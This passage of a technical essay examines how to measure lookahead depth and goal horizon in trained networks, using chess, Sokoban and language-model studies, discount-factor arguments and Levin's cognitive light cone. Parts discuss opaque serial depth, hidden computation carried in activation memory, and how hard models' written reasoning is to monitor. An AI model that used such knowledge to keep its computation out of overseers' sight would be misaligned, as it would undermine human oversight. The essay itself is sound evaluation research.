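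How much a model needs to write depends on the task. Xu, Yu and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on the Parity and Cycle tasks when they had to answer without written reasoning. But across all 12 tasks, Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning on up to 16.2% of problems with little loss of accuracy.

### Using the same layers again

A recurrent network can take more steps in sequence by running the same layers repeatedly. The DRC's thinking steps improved its Sokoban plans this way, but extra steps stopped helping on large boards where the path activations faded. Language models can be built in a similar way. A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times for each token. A latent-reasoning model feeds its final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a word.

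Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term *opaque serial depth* for the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule for what counts as interpretable. A token qualifies if the model learned its meaning from human-understandable material and developers haven't since turned it into a code for something else. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as

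$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (48+17+17) = 4{,}920$. Running all the layers twice per token would double the figure to 9,840. If the same network instead passed 1,000 vectors in a row to itself before writing a word, the figure would be about 4.9 million.

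No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and the figure has grown slowly over recent years. Developers of closed models publish much less. OpenAI's chief scientist says the computation in its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

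Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on hidden computation and does not measure lookahead, because a deep network may use none of its depth to represent the future. The version by Sheffield and colleagues also counts written reasoning as interpretable even if later training has made it unreadable. They accept this because it lets developers calculate the figure before training begins.

### Plans on the page

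Each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so even a very shallow network can carry out a long search if it records its progress in the text. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then steps back and tries the next. On each pass, the network only has to work out the next move, and it writes down an unvisited neighbour of the current node or, if none is left, the previous node.

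*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies the same idea to the tree problem of Brinkmann and colleagues. The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, one edge at a time, and then reverses it. The written path replaces the climb that the six-layer network had to complete in a single pass. But written steps don't always make search easy to learn. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, networks trained on written depth-first searches needed only a few layers but still had trouble with larger graphs.

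Agents extend lookahead further by saving notes, summarising their earlier work, and running programs whose results they read. As long as the notes, summaries and results are all text, they don't increase opaque serial depth as Sheffield and colleagues define it. An agent that works from its notes for a week has the same depth as one pass of the network over the longest text it handles. If an agent's memory stores activations instead of text, hidden computation can continue from one session to the next, and the size of the network no longer limits that computation's depth.

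The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is easily confused with lookahead depth. It is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a time horizon of ten hours may complete a ten-hour programming task in thousands of small steps, choosing each one from its notes and the latest test results, and never look more than a few steps ahead. By contrast, a strong chess player may need only a minute to find a mate in four whose first move makes sense only because of the seventh, counting both players' moves. Time horizon doesn't measure goal horizon either. The model's work on the program might be aimed only at passing the tests that evening, or at an outcome years away.

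Lookahead means using internal information about the future, so its depth depends on what counts as internal. Suppose a coding agent writes a 40-step plan, carries it out, and saves a note about what to do next week. A single forward pass receives the plan as input and may look only a few tokens ahead. The plan is internal to the episode as a whole, and its first step may depend on the fortieth. If the system being measured includes the agent's memory, its plan extends into next week. Any report of this agent's lookahead must therefore specify whether the figure covers one pass, one episode or the whole system, especially if someone wants to use it to certify that the agent has only short-horizon goals.

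## Turning the evidence into a number for lookahead depth

Even studies of the same network count lookahead differently. Cruz's figure of seven moves for Leela includes the move the network is about to make, while Jenner and colleagues describe the third move as two turns ahead. Here $k$ is the number of moves from the present one to the later one, so $k=2$ for the third move and $k=6$ for the seventh.

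### Measuring an effect at each distance

In an invented example, a network solves a one-player puzzle. For each distance $k$, researchers train a probe that reads the activations from a single forward pass and predicts the move the network will make $k$ moves later. On held-out puzzles, the probes are right 95%, 80%, 60%, 35%, 20% and 17% of the time for $k=1$ to $6$. Probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network are right 15% of the time at every distance.

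To subtract the baseline and put all distances on one scale, let $a_k$ be the probe's accuracy and $b_k$ the baseline accuracy, and compute

$$e_k = \frac{a_k - b_k}{1 - b_k}.$$

A probe that only matches the baseline gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 1. At $k=3$ the result is $(0.60-0.15)/(1-0.15)$, or about 0.53.

| Distance $k$, in moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 95% | 80% | 60% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
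| Normalised effect $e_k$ | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In practice, baselines vary with distance. In one type of puzzle, Cruz's probes on a random network did notably better on the first two moves of the line than on later ones. Subtracting a single average baseline would have made the opponent's reply, at $k=1$, look more strongly represented than it is.

A baseline can also be too easy to beat. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes predict the next $N$ actions of an agent in a navigation task. The baseline is $0.25^N$, the chance of guessing every action correctly, which is 25% for one action and 0.1% for five. If an agent mostly keeps going in the same direction, a probe could beat that baseline just by reading the agent's last action. It's safer to train a probe on the raw input as well, and to subtract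 the highest baseline at each distance.

### Three ways to summarise the curve

The most familiar summary is the largest distance at which the effect reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$D_\theta = \max\{k : e_k \ge \theta\}.$$

The invented network has a depth of 3 moves with a threshold of 0.5 and 5 moves with a threshold of 0.05. Both are correct, since the higher threshold shows how far ahead the probe does well and the lower one shows how far ahead it finds any trace. A depth is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

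Another summary is the half-distance, the $k$ at which the effect has fallen to half its value at $k=1$. The effect at $k=1$ is 0.94, so half is 0.47, and a straight line between the values at $k=3$ and $k=4$ crosses that level at 3.2 moves. The half-distance needs no threshold, but it doesn't reflect the effect's initial strength, so a curve one tenth as high would have the same half-distance.

The third is the sum of the normalised effects,

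$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k,$$

where $K$ is the largest distance tested. Here it is about 2.6 moves. In an idealised case, the sum is an average depth. Suppose the network looks a definite distance ahead in each position, and the probe reads every move within that distance perfectly and matches the baseline beyond it. Then $e_k$ is the share of positions where the network looks at least $k$ moves ahead, and adding up these shares gives the average distance. Real probes aren't so tidy, but the sum uses the whole curve and doesn't jump when one value crosses a line. Negative values should stay in the sum, because otherwise random errors can only increase it.

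Leela's curve doesn't always fall with distance, since the opponent's second reply ($k=3$) was harder to predict than the player's move after it ($k=4$). Patching the opponent's replies had no clear direct effect, but patching the player's next move had a large one. If we stopped counting at the first distance without an effect, we would miss the player's next move and give Leela a causal depth of 0. So in a two-player game, it makes sense to plot the player's and the opponent's moves as separate curves.

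### How uncertain the number is

Suppose the accuracies in the invented example come from 400 held-out puzzles. The 95% interval for the effect at $k=3$ runs from about 0.47 to 0.59, so we can't be sure that the effect reaches the higher threshold of 0.5. At $k=5$ the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.10, so we can't be sure that the effect reaches the lower threshold of 0.05 either. The depth could therefore be 2 instead of 3 at the higher threshold, and 4 instead of 5 at the lower one. Researchers would need about 11,000 puzzles to put the whole interval at $k=5$ above 0.05, even if they knew the baseline exactly. The sum is uncertain by only about 0.1, assuming that the errors at different distances are independent.

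The baseline is also uncertain. If it were 17% instead of 15%, the effect at $k=5$ would be 0.04 and the depth at the lower threshold would fall to 4. Jenner and colleagues' baseline for Leela was uncertain by two percentage points.

Probes also vary from one training run to the next. Jenner and colleagues combined the two sources of error as

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{accuracy}}^2},$$

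where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ comes from retraining the probe and $\sigma_{\text{accuracy}}$ from having a limited number of test puzzles. They add that unknown systematic errors might be far larger than these statistical ones.

For a summary such as $D_\theta$, the bootstrap is easier to use. Taufeeque and colleagues used it for their scores on the DRC, drawing 1,000 samples from their data with replacement and recalculating the result for each. Applied to depth, this would show how often the estimate is 4 and how often it is 5. Each draw should take whole puzzles or levels instead of single steps. Even then, the interval describes only one trained network, and another trained the same way might look further ahead.

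### Causal depth

Causal depth is the largest $k$ at which changing the represented future changes the present choice as predicted. To measure it, researchers overwrite the represented move $k$ steps ahead with a different one, having first written down which present move should follow. Let $u_k$ be the share of cases in which the network then makes that move, and $r_k$ the share after a random edit of the same size. The normalised effect and the depth follow as before:

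$$c_k = \frac{u_k - r_k}{1 - r_k}, \qquad D^{\text{causal}}_\theta = \max\{k : c_k \ge \theta\}.$$

For the invented network, say that random edits produce the predicted move 10% of the time:

| Distance $k$, in moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in the present move | 80% | 60% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Normalised effect $c_k$ | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

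The causal depth is 2 moves at either threshold. The definition requires a predicted change because an edit that merely damages the network will also change its moves. It requires a change in the *present* choice because an edit could alter the move five steps from now without changing the current one. That would show that the network stores a plan it will later carry out, but not that the plan affects what it does now.

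The result should read "probe depth 5 moves, causal depth 2 moves, both at a threshold of 0.05". The average, 3.5, wouldn't describe anything the network does. It would also be the same for a network with a probe depth of 2 and a causal depth of 5, which is possible if the network spreads information over several positions and the probe reads only one. Reporting both depths also helps decide what to test next. In the invented network, the information about moves at distances 3 to 5 may be a by-product that the network doesn't use, or the network may have backup copies of it that survived the edits. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story writing, similarly treats how well future events can be decoded separately from how steering changes the events in the story.

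The formula doesn't fit every causal measure. A fall in log-odds, for example, has no maximum, so no value corresponds to a perfect score of 1. For Leela at $k=2$, we can instead subtract the 0.55 for other squares from the 1.88 for the third move's square and report an excess of 1.33. Dividing by the largest effect in the experiment, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do with mutual information, lets us compare effects within one setting but not between networks.

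### What moves the number

Measured depth depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose a network looks ahead in one position out of ten and relies on pattern recognition in the rest. On the positions where it looks ahead, the effect at $k=3$ is 0.6, so its depth is at least 3 at a threshold of 0.5. Averaged over all positions, the effect can't exceed 0.1 at any distance, so the depth at the same threshold is 0. Testing only hard cases, as Jenner and colleagues did, measures what a network can do. An average over ordinary cases mostly measures how often the network looks ahead. A full report would give the depth on hard inputs and the share of ordinary inputs on which the effect appears.

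Test inputs must require the right amount of foresight, as well as being hard. *AquaMend* (2026) compares programmed planners in a task where an agent has to find out which of several beliefs about its surroundings is wrong. The programmers set how many observations ahead each planner looks, so its depth is known exactly. With four candidate beliefs, looking three observations ahead gave an expected cost of 3.484, and looking two ahead gave 3.679. With six, both planners had an expected cost of 4.000, as did a short-sighted method, and only a planner that evaluated the complete chain of observations did better, at 3.750. Using only the six-belief problems would therefore have made depths of two and three look the same.

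If researchers keep only solved cases, their results don't show how far ahead a network looks when it fails. Most of the chess experiments had to do this because nobody has recorded the line that Leela follows when it misses a solution. In Sokoban, the labels come from the network's own later moves, so researchers can include levels it fails. Nainani and colleagues tested only Python tasks that Gemma 2 2B had solved, so their results have the same limitation as those chess experiments.

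In two-player games, the opponent limits how well any probe can do. If Black has two equally good replies, each followed by a different move from White, nobody can predict White's next move more than half the time. With a 15% baseline, a probe with 48% accuracy has a normalised effect of only 0.39, although it is almost as good as possible. One remedy is to replace the 1 in the formula with the best achievable accuracy $m_k$:

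$$e_k = \frac{a_k - b_k}{m_k - b_k}.$$

With $m_k = 0.5$, the effect rises to 0.94. The chess studies instead kept only puzzles where the reply was more or less forced, which brings $m_k$ close to 1. Cruz dropped that condition for the seven-move puzzles, so part of the weakness at $k=6$ may come from a lower maximum, which nobody has measured.

Probe size also matters, but larger probes aren't always better. The navigation study tested probes with one, two and four layers on an agent running GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. After the model had written its reasoning, the two-layer probe did better than the four-layer one and predicted the next action 66.49% of the time. The timing of the measurement also changed the curve. Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four actions, but activations from before it were better from five actions onwards.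 Measuring only after the reasoning would therefore have produced a curve that falls too quickly.

Causal depth also depends on how researchers make and score their edits. On hard Sokoban levels, Taufeeque and colleagues saw an effect only with their more exact editing rule. Their success rate for box directions was 49.3% on average but 82.5% when success with any alternative direction counted, so the same edits would pass a threshold of 0.5 only under the second scoring method.

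Trying many edits and keeping the best one also raises the score. Maar and colleagues tested steering at every layer and at two positions and kept the combination with the largest effect, so their success rates are best cases. That is reasonable for showing that an effect exists, but to estimate depth, researchers should choose the layer, position and strength on one set of inputs and measure the effect on another. They also have to decide how to count edits that produce nonsense. Nainani and colleagues labeled these "can't say" and left them out of their figures. If 20 edits in 100 work as predicted and 30 produce nonsense, the success rate is 20% with the nonsense included and 29% without it.

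### The figures for real networks

For Leela at $k=2$, the probe's 92% accuracy and the 15% baseline give a normalised effect of 0.91. For GPT-J, the next token is the present choice, so the token after it is at $k=1$. At that distance, Pal and colleagues' 48% accuracy and 20% word-pair baseline give about 0.35. Most of the other results don't include enough figures to calculate a normalised effect at each distance.

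| Network and unit | Probe depth | Causal depth | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, moves by either player | 2, with an effect of 0.91, and faint signs at 6 | 2, or 4 in some types of puzzle, with a small effect at 6 | Selected puzzles, mostly with a forced reply |
| DRC, environment steps | 50, with over 90% accuracy | Not measured by distance | Many levels take fewer than 50 steps |
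| GPT-J, tokens | 1, with an effect of 0.35, and tests up to 3 | Not measured | Only cases where it got the next token right |
| Gemma 2 2B, tokens | Not measured by distance | 8, in one Python task | Solved tasks only |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, words | Not measured by distance | 3, in one couplet | A single example from a private model |

Ranking the networks by these figures would be a mistake. A step in Sokoban may only move the agent across an empty floor, whereas every move in a chess combination changes the position. The probes also predict different things. Leela's probe predicts the square of one particular future move. The DRC's probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave a given square, regardless of when, so a correct prediction 50 steps ahead doesn't mean that the network represents when the push will happen.

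Dividing each depth by the length of the task wouldn't help much. The knight sacrifice on g6 leads to mate at $k=2$, and a 50-step forecast often reaches the end of a Sokoban level, so both networks would score 100%. Counting decisions might be fairer, for example by leaving out steps with only one sensible action, but researchers would have to agree on what counts as a decision.

The DRC's empty causal entry is the easiest gap to fill. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where a box was. They could instead edit a square that the box will reach 10, 20 or 30 steps later, so that its planned route no longer works, and record whether the agent's current action changes to suit another route.

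### Calibrating on networks with a known depth

Psychologists have estimated how far ahead people plan by fitting models to their moves, as van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did for a variant of four-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes one such model, which scores boards by their features, builds a tree of moves along the most promising line and prunes weak branches. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* includes a similar model that expands the tree 636 times, the average from a fit to experienced players. This corresponds to a search about five moves deep. The depth estimate depends on the model being right, because a player who recognises good moves by pattern might look like a deep searcher.

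Researchers can check such an estimate by building a network that looks exactly three moves ahead, which they can't do with a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make networks whose workings are known. One is to compile a program directly into a transformer's parameters, as the tool *Tracr* (2023) does. The other is to train an ordinary network while forcing chosen parts of it to carry out the steps of a known program. *InterpBench* (2024) used a form of the second method to produce 85 test networks from compiled programs. These networks are for testing interpretability methods in general and don't vary in lookahead depth.

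A test set for lookahead could contain networks known to look 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps ahead on the same puzzles. It should also include a network that computes the fifth move ahead only for a separate output that is not connected to the part choosing the current move. The correct probe depth for this network would be 5 and the correct causal depth 0, so it would test whether the causal method can distinguish information the network uses to choose a move from information it only computes. A second team would then run the complete procedure without knowing the true depths. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed would be a useful next test, because it learned its method in ordinary training.

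Xu, Jettkant and Ruis came close to this kind of calibration with their star-shaped graphs, but they tested answers rather than probes. They used the same kind of scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted a branch length as within the model's reach if guessing would score that well less than once in 100,000 tries. They left out two-step branches because a model can solve those without looking ahead, by copying the node next to the target.

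The results show that the length of the training problems is a poor guide to a network's depth. The best language models trained on five-step branches also solved some eight-step ones, but those trained directly on eight-step branches never did better than guessing. Labelling a calibration set by training length would therefore assign a depth of 5 to some networks that can look 8 steps ahead, and a depth of 8 to some that may not look ahead at all. The labels have to come from a mechanism that someone has built into the network or traced in it.

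*Tracr* recommends treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, since nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Researchers can discard a procedure that reports 5 for a compiled network with a lookahead depth of 2, but one that correctly reports 2 could still be wrong about Leela.

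## Why lookahead depth and goal horizon can differ

Even if a well-calibrated test shows that a system looks ten steps ahead, the system may not be pursuing outcomes about ten steps away. Likewise, a system that looks only one step ahead may be pursuing later outcomes. A simple choice between two rewards shows how both can happen.

### One point now or three points later

An agent can take 1 point now, which ends the game, or wait 10 steps for 3 points. Its preference depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth $3 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 2.71 points now, so the agent prefers to wait. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later reward is worth only about 0.32 points now, so the agent prefers the immediate point.

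An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 might look only one step ahead. It predicts which state each action leads to, then uses a learned value function to estimate the total discounted reward it can still collect from that state. The first state on the waiting route has a value of 2.74, which is 2.71 after discounting by one more step, so the agent waits. Its behaviour reliably brings about an outcome ten steps away, even though it represents neither the remaining nine steps nor the reward at the end.

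An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 might represent all ten steps to a reward of 3 points and still take 1 point now, because it values the later reward at only 0.32 points. The size of the later reward still affects its choice, since the agent would value 10 points at 1.07 and wait for them. Probes and interventions could therefore both find a lookahead depth of ten steps, although the agent gives a reward at that distance only 11% of the weight of an immediate one.

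If the two agents exchange lookahead depths but keep their discount factors, their choices stay the same:

| Lookahead | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with exact values | Waits (2.71 against 1) | Takes the point (0.32 against 1) |
| Ten steps | Waits (2.71 against 1) | Takes the point (0.32 against 1) |

A discount factor of 0.8 gives every future reward some weight, so this agent's goal isn't strictly short-horizon. But a system with a strictly short-horizon goal can also look far ahead. A bond trader who cares only about today's profit has to work out what a bond will pay over the next thirty years, because that determines what a buyer will offer for it today.

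### Why extra steps change nothing

The table illustrates a general result. With an exact value function, looking $n$ steps ahead selects the same optimal actions for every $n$ of at least 1. The reason is the Bellman equation, which in a game without chance is

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \,\bigr].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any behaviour can collect from state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $s'$ is the next state. The equation means that the best total from a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus $\gamma$ times the best total from the next state.

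An agent that looks $n$ steps ahead scores its present action $a_0$ by trying out the actions that could follow, adding up the rewards and using the value function for everything after that:

$$Q_n(s_0,a_0) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}} \left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n) \right].$$

If $n$ is at least 2, the last simulated action contributes $\gamma^{n-1}\,[\,r_{n-1} + \gamma V^*(s_n)\,]$ to this score. By the Bellman equation, the bracket's maximum value is $V^*(s_{n-1})$, which an agent looking $n-1$ steps ahead uses at that point. The two agents therefore give every action the same score. Repeating the argument until $n$ is 1 shows that an agent looking one step ahead gives the same scores too. In the waiting game, an agent that looks five steps ahead finds a state worth 2.85 and discounts it five times, which again gives 2.71.

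The argument still works if actions have random results, with averages replacing the single outcomes. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) uses a more general form that also covers inexact values, in which looking $n$ steps ahead is equivalent to updating the whole value function $n-1$ times with the Bellman equation and then looking one step ahead. The update leaves an exact value function unchanged, so the extra steps make no difference. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* give the one-step result as part of the fundamental theorem of the field: always choosing the action that scores best under the optimal value function is optimal.

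The equation also explains how training can replace lookahead. Suppose every state in the waiting game starts with a value of zero, and each round of training updates all the values with the Bellman equation. After one round, only the tenth state on the waiting route reflects the 3 points, so an agent has to look ten steps ahead to take them into account. After four rounds, the seventh state also reflects them, and seven steps of lookahead are enough. After ten rounds, the first state does too, and one step is enough. The value function then stores the result of a computation that the agent would otherwise have to do each time it chooses.

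A stored value contains much less information than a plan. A value of 2.74 could represent 3 points nine steps from now or 2.74 points immediately. The value is information about the future in a loose sense, but a probe can't recover the number of steps to the reward from it.

### When the values are wrong

Trained value functions are only estimates. If the estimate for the first state on the waiting route were below about 1.01, the one-step agent would take the immediate point. Looking further ahead could correct this mistake by reaching states with more accurate value estimates.

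Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, calculated how much reward an agent can lose through such errors. Suppose that no value is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, that the agent predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, and that it always finds the best sequence of actions. Its loss from looking $n$ steps ahead is then at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}\,\varepsilon.$$

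With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is $198\varepsilon$ for one step of lookahead and about $19\varepsilon$ for ten. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is $8\varepsilon$ for one step. In the worst case, the same error in the values reduces a far-sighted agent's performance much more.

Errors can also build up while an agent learns. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) gives a bound for agents that alternate between estimating the value of their current behaviour and improving that behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows a long-run loss of up to 19,800 times the error in the estimates. These are worst cases, but they give some support to inferring goals from depth as a rule of thumb. Good values for distant outcomes may be hard to learn, so an agent that pursues such outcomes has more reason to look ahead.

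However, lookahead adds its own errors, because agents usually have to learn to predict the effects of their actions. Sikchi and colleagues' full bound includes a term for these errors that grows with every simulated step. The best depth therefore depends on how accurate the agent's value function is compared with its predictions. Two agents with the same goal could do best with very different depths, and one agent's best depth could change as its value function improves, even if its goal stays the same.

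Lookahead depth does limit goal horizon in a planner that adds up the rewards over the next $n$ steps and has no value function, because the planner gives no weight to anything later. Sikchi and colleagues treat it as an agent that gives every state a value of zero. If such a planner looked five steps ahead in the waiting game, it would take the immediate point even with a discount factor of 0.99, because the reward for waiting would come after those five steps. To apply this reasoning to a trained network, researchers would have to show that the network has no stored values, which could be spread across many of its parameters.

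### Leela's value head and the end of the game

The value head of the chess network Leela learns from the final results of games Leela plays against itself. Every position in a won game counts as leading to a win, even if the game continued for another fifty moves. The value head's estimates can therefore reflect outcomes far beyond the third move of a line, the depth at which the evidence for lookahead in Leela is strongest.

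Final results also affect the policy head, but less directly, because it learns to imitate a tree search that relies on the value head's ratings.

One-step lookahead with a learned value function compares moves by rating the positions they lead to. In almost all of the forgotten puzzles, doing this with the value head would have favoured the right move over the one Leela chose.

The value head shares its 15 layers with the policy head, so it may also look ahead within a forward pass. Jenner and colleagues measured effects only on the policy output, so their experiments can't distinguish what the value head computes about the position from what it has learned from past games.

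Leela's cautious style of play could be another kind of stored foresight. Keeping the king safe may help win a game dozens of moves later, and a network can learn to do it without representing any of those moves. In some of the forgotten puzzles, this preference for safety outweighed a checkmate only two moves after the current one, even though Leela represented the mating move. The preference probably developed because it helps win whole games.

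### Whether a habit can have a goal

A natural objection is that the one-step agent in the waiting game isn't pursuing anything ten steps away. Training favoured waiting because waiting led to 3 points, and it left behind a number that makes the agent wait. On this view, the agent has only a habit, and the goal was part of the training.

One way to test this is to change the route to the outcome and see whether the behaviour adjusts. Suppose an agent has learned a value for every square of a maze with a prize in one corner, and always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value. If the agent starts in a different part of the maze, it still heads for the prize. If a new wall blocks its usual path, it may go back and forth in front of the wall until more training corrects the values. If the prize moves, the agent goes to the old corner. Its behaviour adjusts to a new starting point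 but not to a change in the maze, so it is less flexible than planning and more flexible than a fixed sequence of movements.

A value function can do better if its input shows the whole maze, including the walls and the prize. Its estimates can then change as soon as a wall appears, even if the agent still looks only one step ahead. If that agent keeps reaching the prize by new routes in mazes it has never seen, calling its behaviour a habit no longer explains much. The habit objection is stronger against the agent in the waiting game if its input doesn't show the late reward. If someone removed the 3 points, that agent would keep waiting until it learned that they were gone.

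Leela's results on this test are mixed. Almost every game requires a new way to win, and its policy head often finds one. But in a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles Leela solved. The policy head seems to adjust less well when winning requires sacrificing a piece. The search that the policy head learns to imitate adjusts much better, finding the correct move in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. So whether Leela adjusts its behaviour to win depends partly on whether "Leela" means the policy network alone or the network with its search.

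Some of the clearest examples of such adjustment come from biology. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial parts experimenters had moved to abnormal positions. The parts moved along paths they would never normally take and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. In another case, experimenters made kidney cells much larger than usual. A tubule normally has about ten cells around its circumference, but single enlarged cells bent around themselves to form tubules of the same diameter. The tissue passes the test whether or not anything in it simulates the steps.

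Whether passing is enough to have a goal depends on what a goal is. On a representational account, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the outcome and guides its actions. This account explains how a system can have a goal that it never gets the chance to act on, and it distinguishes goals from reliable side effects. It also implies that the one-step agent doesn't have the 3 points as a goal, because its value of 2.74 doesn't represent them in particular.

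On a dispositional account, a system's goals depend on what it would do in a range of circumstances. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is close to this. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them, which is justified to the extent that this predicts the system's behaviour. Levin describes his approach as a kind of intentional stance that also applies to systems without brains.

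A dispositional account can attribute goals to too many things. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, but few people would say that it has a goal. Levin's general test is whether a description improves prediction and control compared with the alternatives. The ball's motion can already be predicted from gravity, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing, whereas knowing that a tadpole's tissues work towards a normal face helps predict how they will respond to a new disturbance.

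Goal horizon is defined by the outcomes that behaviour is organised to bring about, so it fits the dispositional account better. On a strict representational account, a system can pursue only outcomes that it represents and uses in its choices, so its goals can't extend further than its lookahead. That would support half of the inference from depth to goals, but measurements could still miss a distant goal. A person may save for a cottage by the sea without picturing the years in between or knowing when they will buy it, so researchers using a probe for what happens exactly $k$ steps later would have no fixed $k$ to test. The other half of the inference, from deep lookahead to distant goals, fails on either account, because the bond trader represents payments thirty years away but wants only today's profit.

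The representational account would exclude the 3 points from the one-step agent's goals, even though the agent reliably collects them. This is also a practical drawback, because anyone who wants to know what a system will bring about has to consider those outcomes too, at least while conditions stay similar to those in training.

### Levin's cognitive light cone

Levin proposed comparing very different systems by the scale of their goals. He plots time on one axis and space on the other, then marks the most distant events that a system can measure and tries to regulate. He calls the enclosed region the system's *cognitive light cone*, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can influence one another. A tick's cone hardly extends beyond its immediate surroundings. A dog's is larger, but Levin thinks it impossible to make a dog care about events two weeks ahead or several miles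 away. People can plan decades ahead and worry about what will happen to the sun.

Levin's discussion of cancer shows how a goal can extend beyond what any single part of a system could foresee. Cells in a healthy body maintain its organs for decades, though in many tissues each cell lives for only a small part of that time. Levin attributes this long horizon to the cells as a collective. In cancer, cells lose the electrical connections that coordinate them with their neighbours, and their horizon may shrink to a year or less, since their growth can kill the body they depend on. In genetically normal tadpoles, changing the voltage of certain cells was enough to make pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer. This result supports his claim that communication between cells matters, but it doesn't measure a goal horizon.

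Levin's cognitive light cone measures the scale of a system's goals rather than how far ahead it simulates, but his original definition doesn't fully separate goals from foresight. The definition also covers what a system can model, and the future part of the diagram shows how far ahead the system can predict. A dog's short cone could therefore mean that the dog can't foresee the next month, or that it can but doesn't care about it.

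*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, distinguishes more clearly between how large an agent's goals can be and what the agent can sense or affect. The light cone's boundary shows only the first. The paper draws a separate cone for the states an agent can physically reach, and points out that an agent can care about something too distant for it ever to influence. But *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* describes the light cone as a limit on the goals an agent can "represent and pursue", which makes representation part of the definition again.

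The light cone also differs from goal horizon because it marks the largest goals a system can pursue. Someone who can plan for retirement may now only be deciding what to have for lunch. Levin calls the diagram semi-quantitative and acknowledges that identifying an unfamiliar system's goals takes considerable experimental work.

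## Ways to measure goal horizon more directly

Psychologists and economists measure how much people care about the future by asking them to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Researchers now offer language models the same choices. They also infer discount factors from the models' ordinary behaviour, score how well a goal explains that behaviour, and look for the goal inside the network.

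### Making a reward wait

Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or a larger reward after 10 steps. We raise the later reward until the agent chooses each option equally often, which happens at 2 points. If the agent values points in proportion to their number and discounts by the same factor $\gamma$ at every step, then

$$2\gamma^{10} = 1, \qquad \gamma = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933.$$

This agent's weights on the present and all later steps, $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 15. This sum is a common definition of the *effective horizon*, in steps. A discount factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.8 gives 5. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. For this agent, a reward 15 steps away has 35% of the weight of an immediate one.

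Testing a second delay shows whether the discount factor is constant. If it is, an agent that is indifferent between 1 point now and 2 points after 10 steps should require 4 points to wait 20 steps. Economists often model people as discounting hyperbolically instead, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for a reward after $t$ steps. A hyperbolic agent with the same indifference point has $k=0.1$ and would accept 3 points after 20 steps. An agent with a strictly short-horizon goal would refuse any reward that arrives after its time limit, so testers have to try very large rewards to distinguish it from an agent that discounts steeply.

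The result also depends on how the agent values points. If it values them by their square root, 2 points are worth 1.41 times as much as 1, which raises the discount factor to 0.966 and the effective horizon to 29 steps. The calculation also assumes that the agent expects the later reward to arrive. As *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out, a discount factor can also represent uncertainty about when a task will end. An agent that values rewards equally at all times, but expects a 6.7% chance that the game will end at each step, makes the same choices as our agent with a factor of 0.933.

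### Language models and imaginary money

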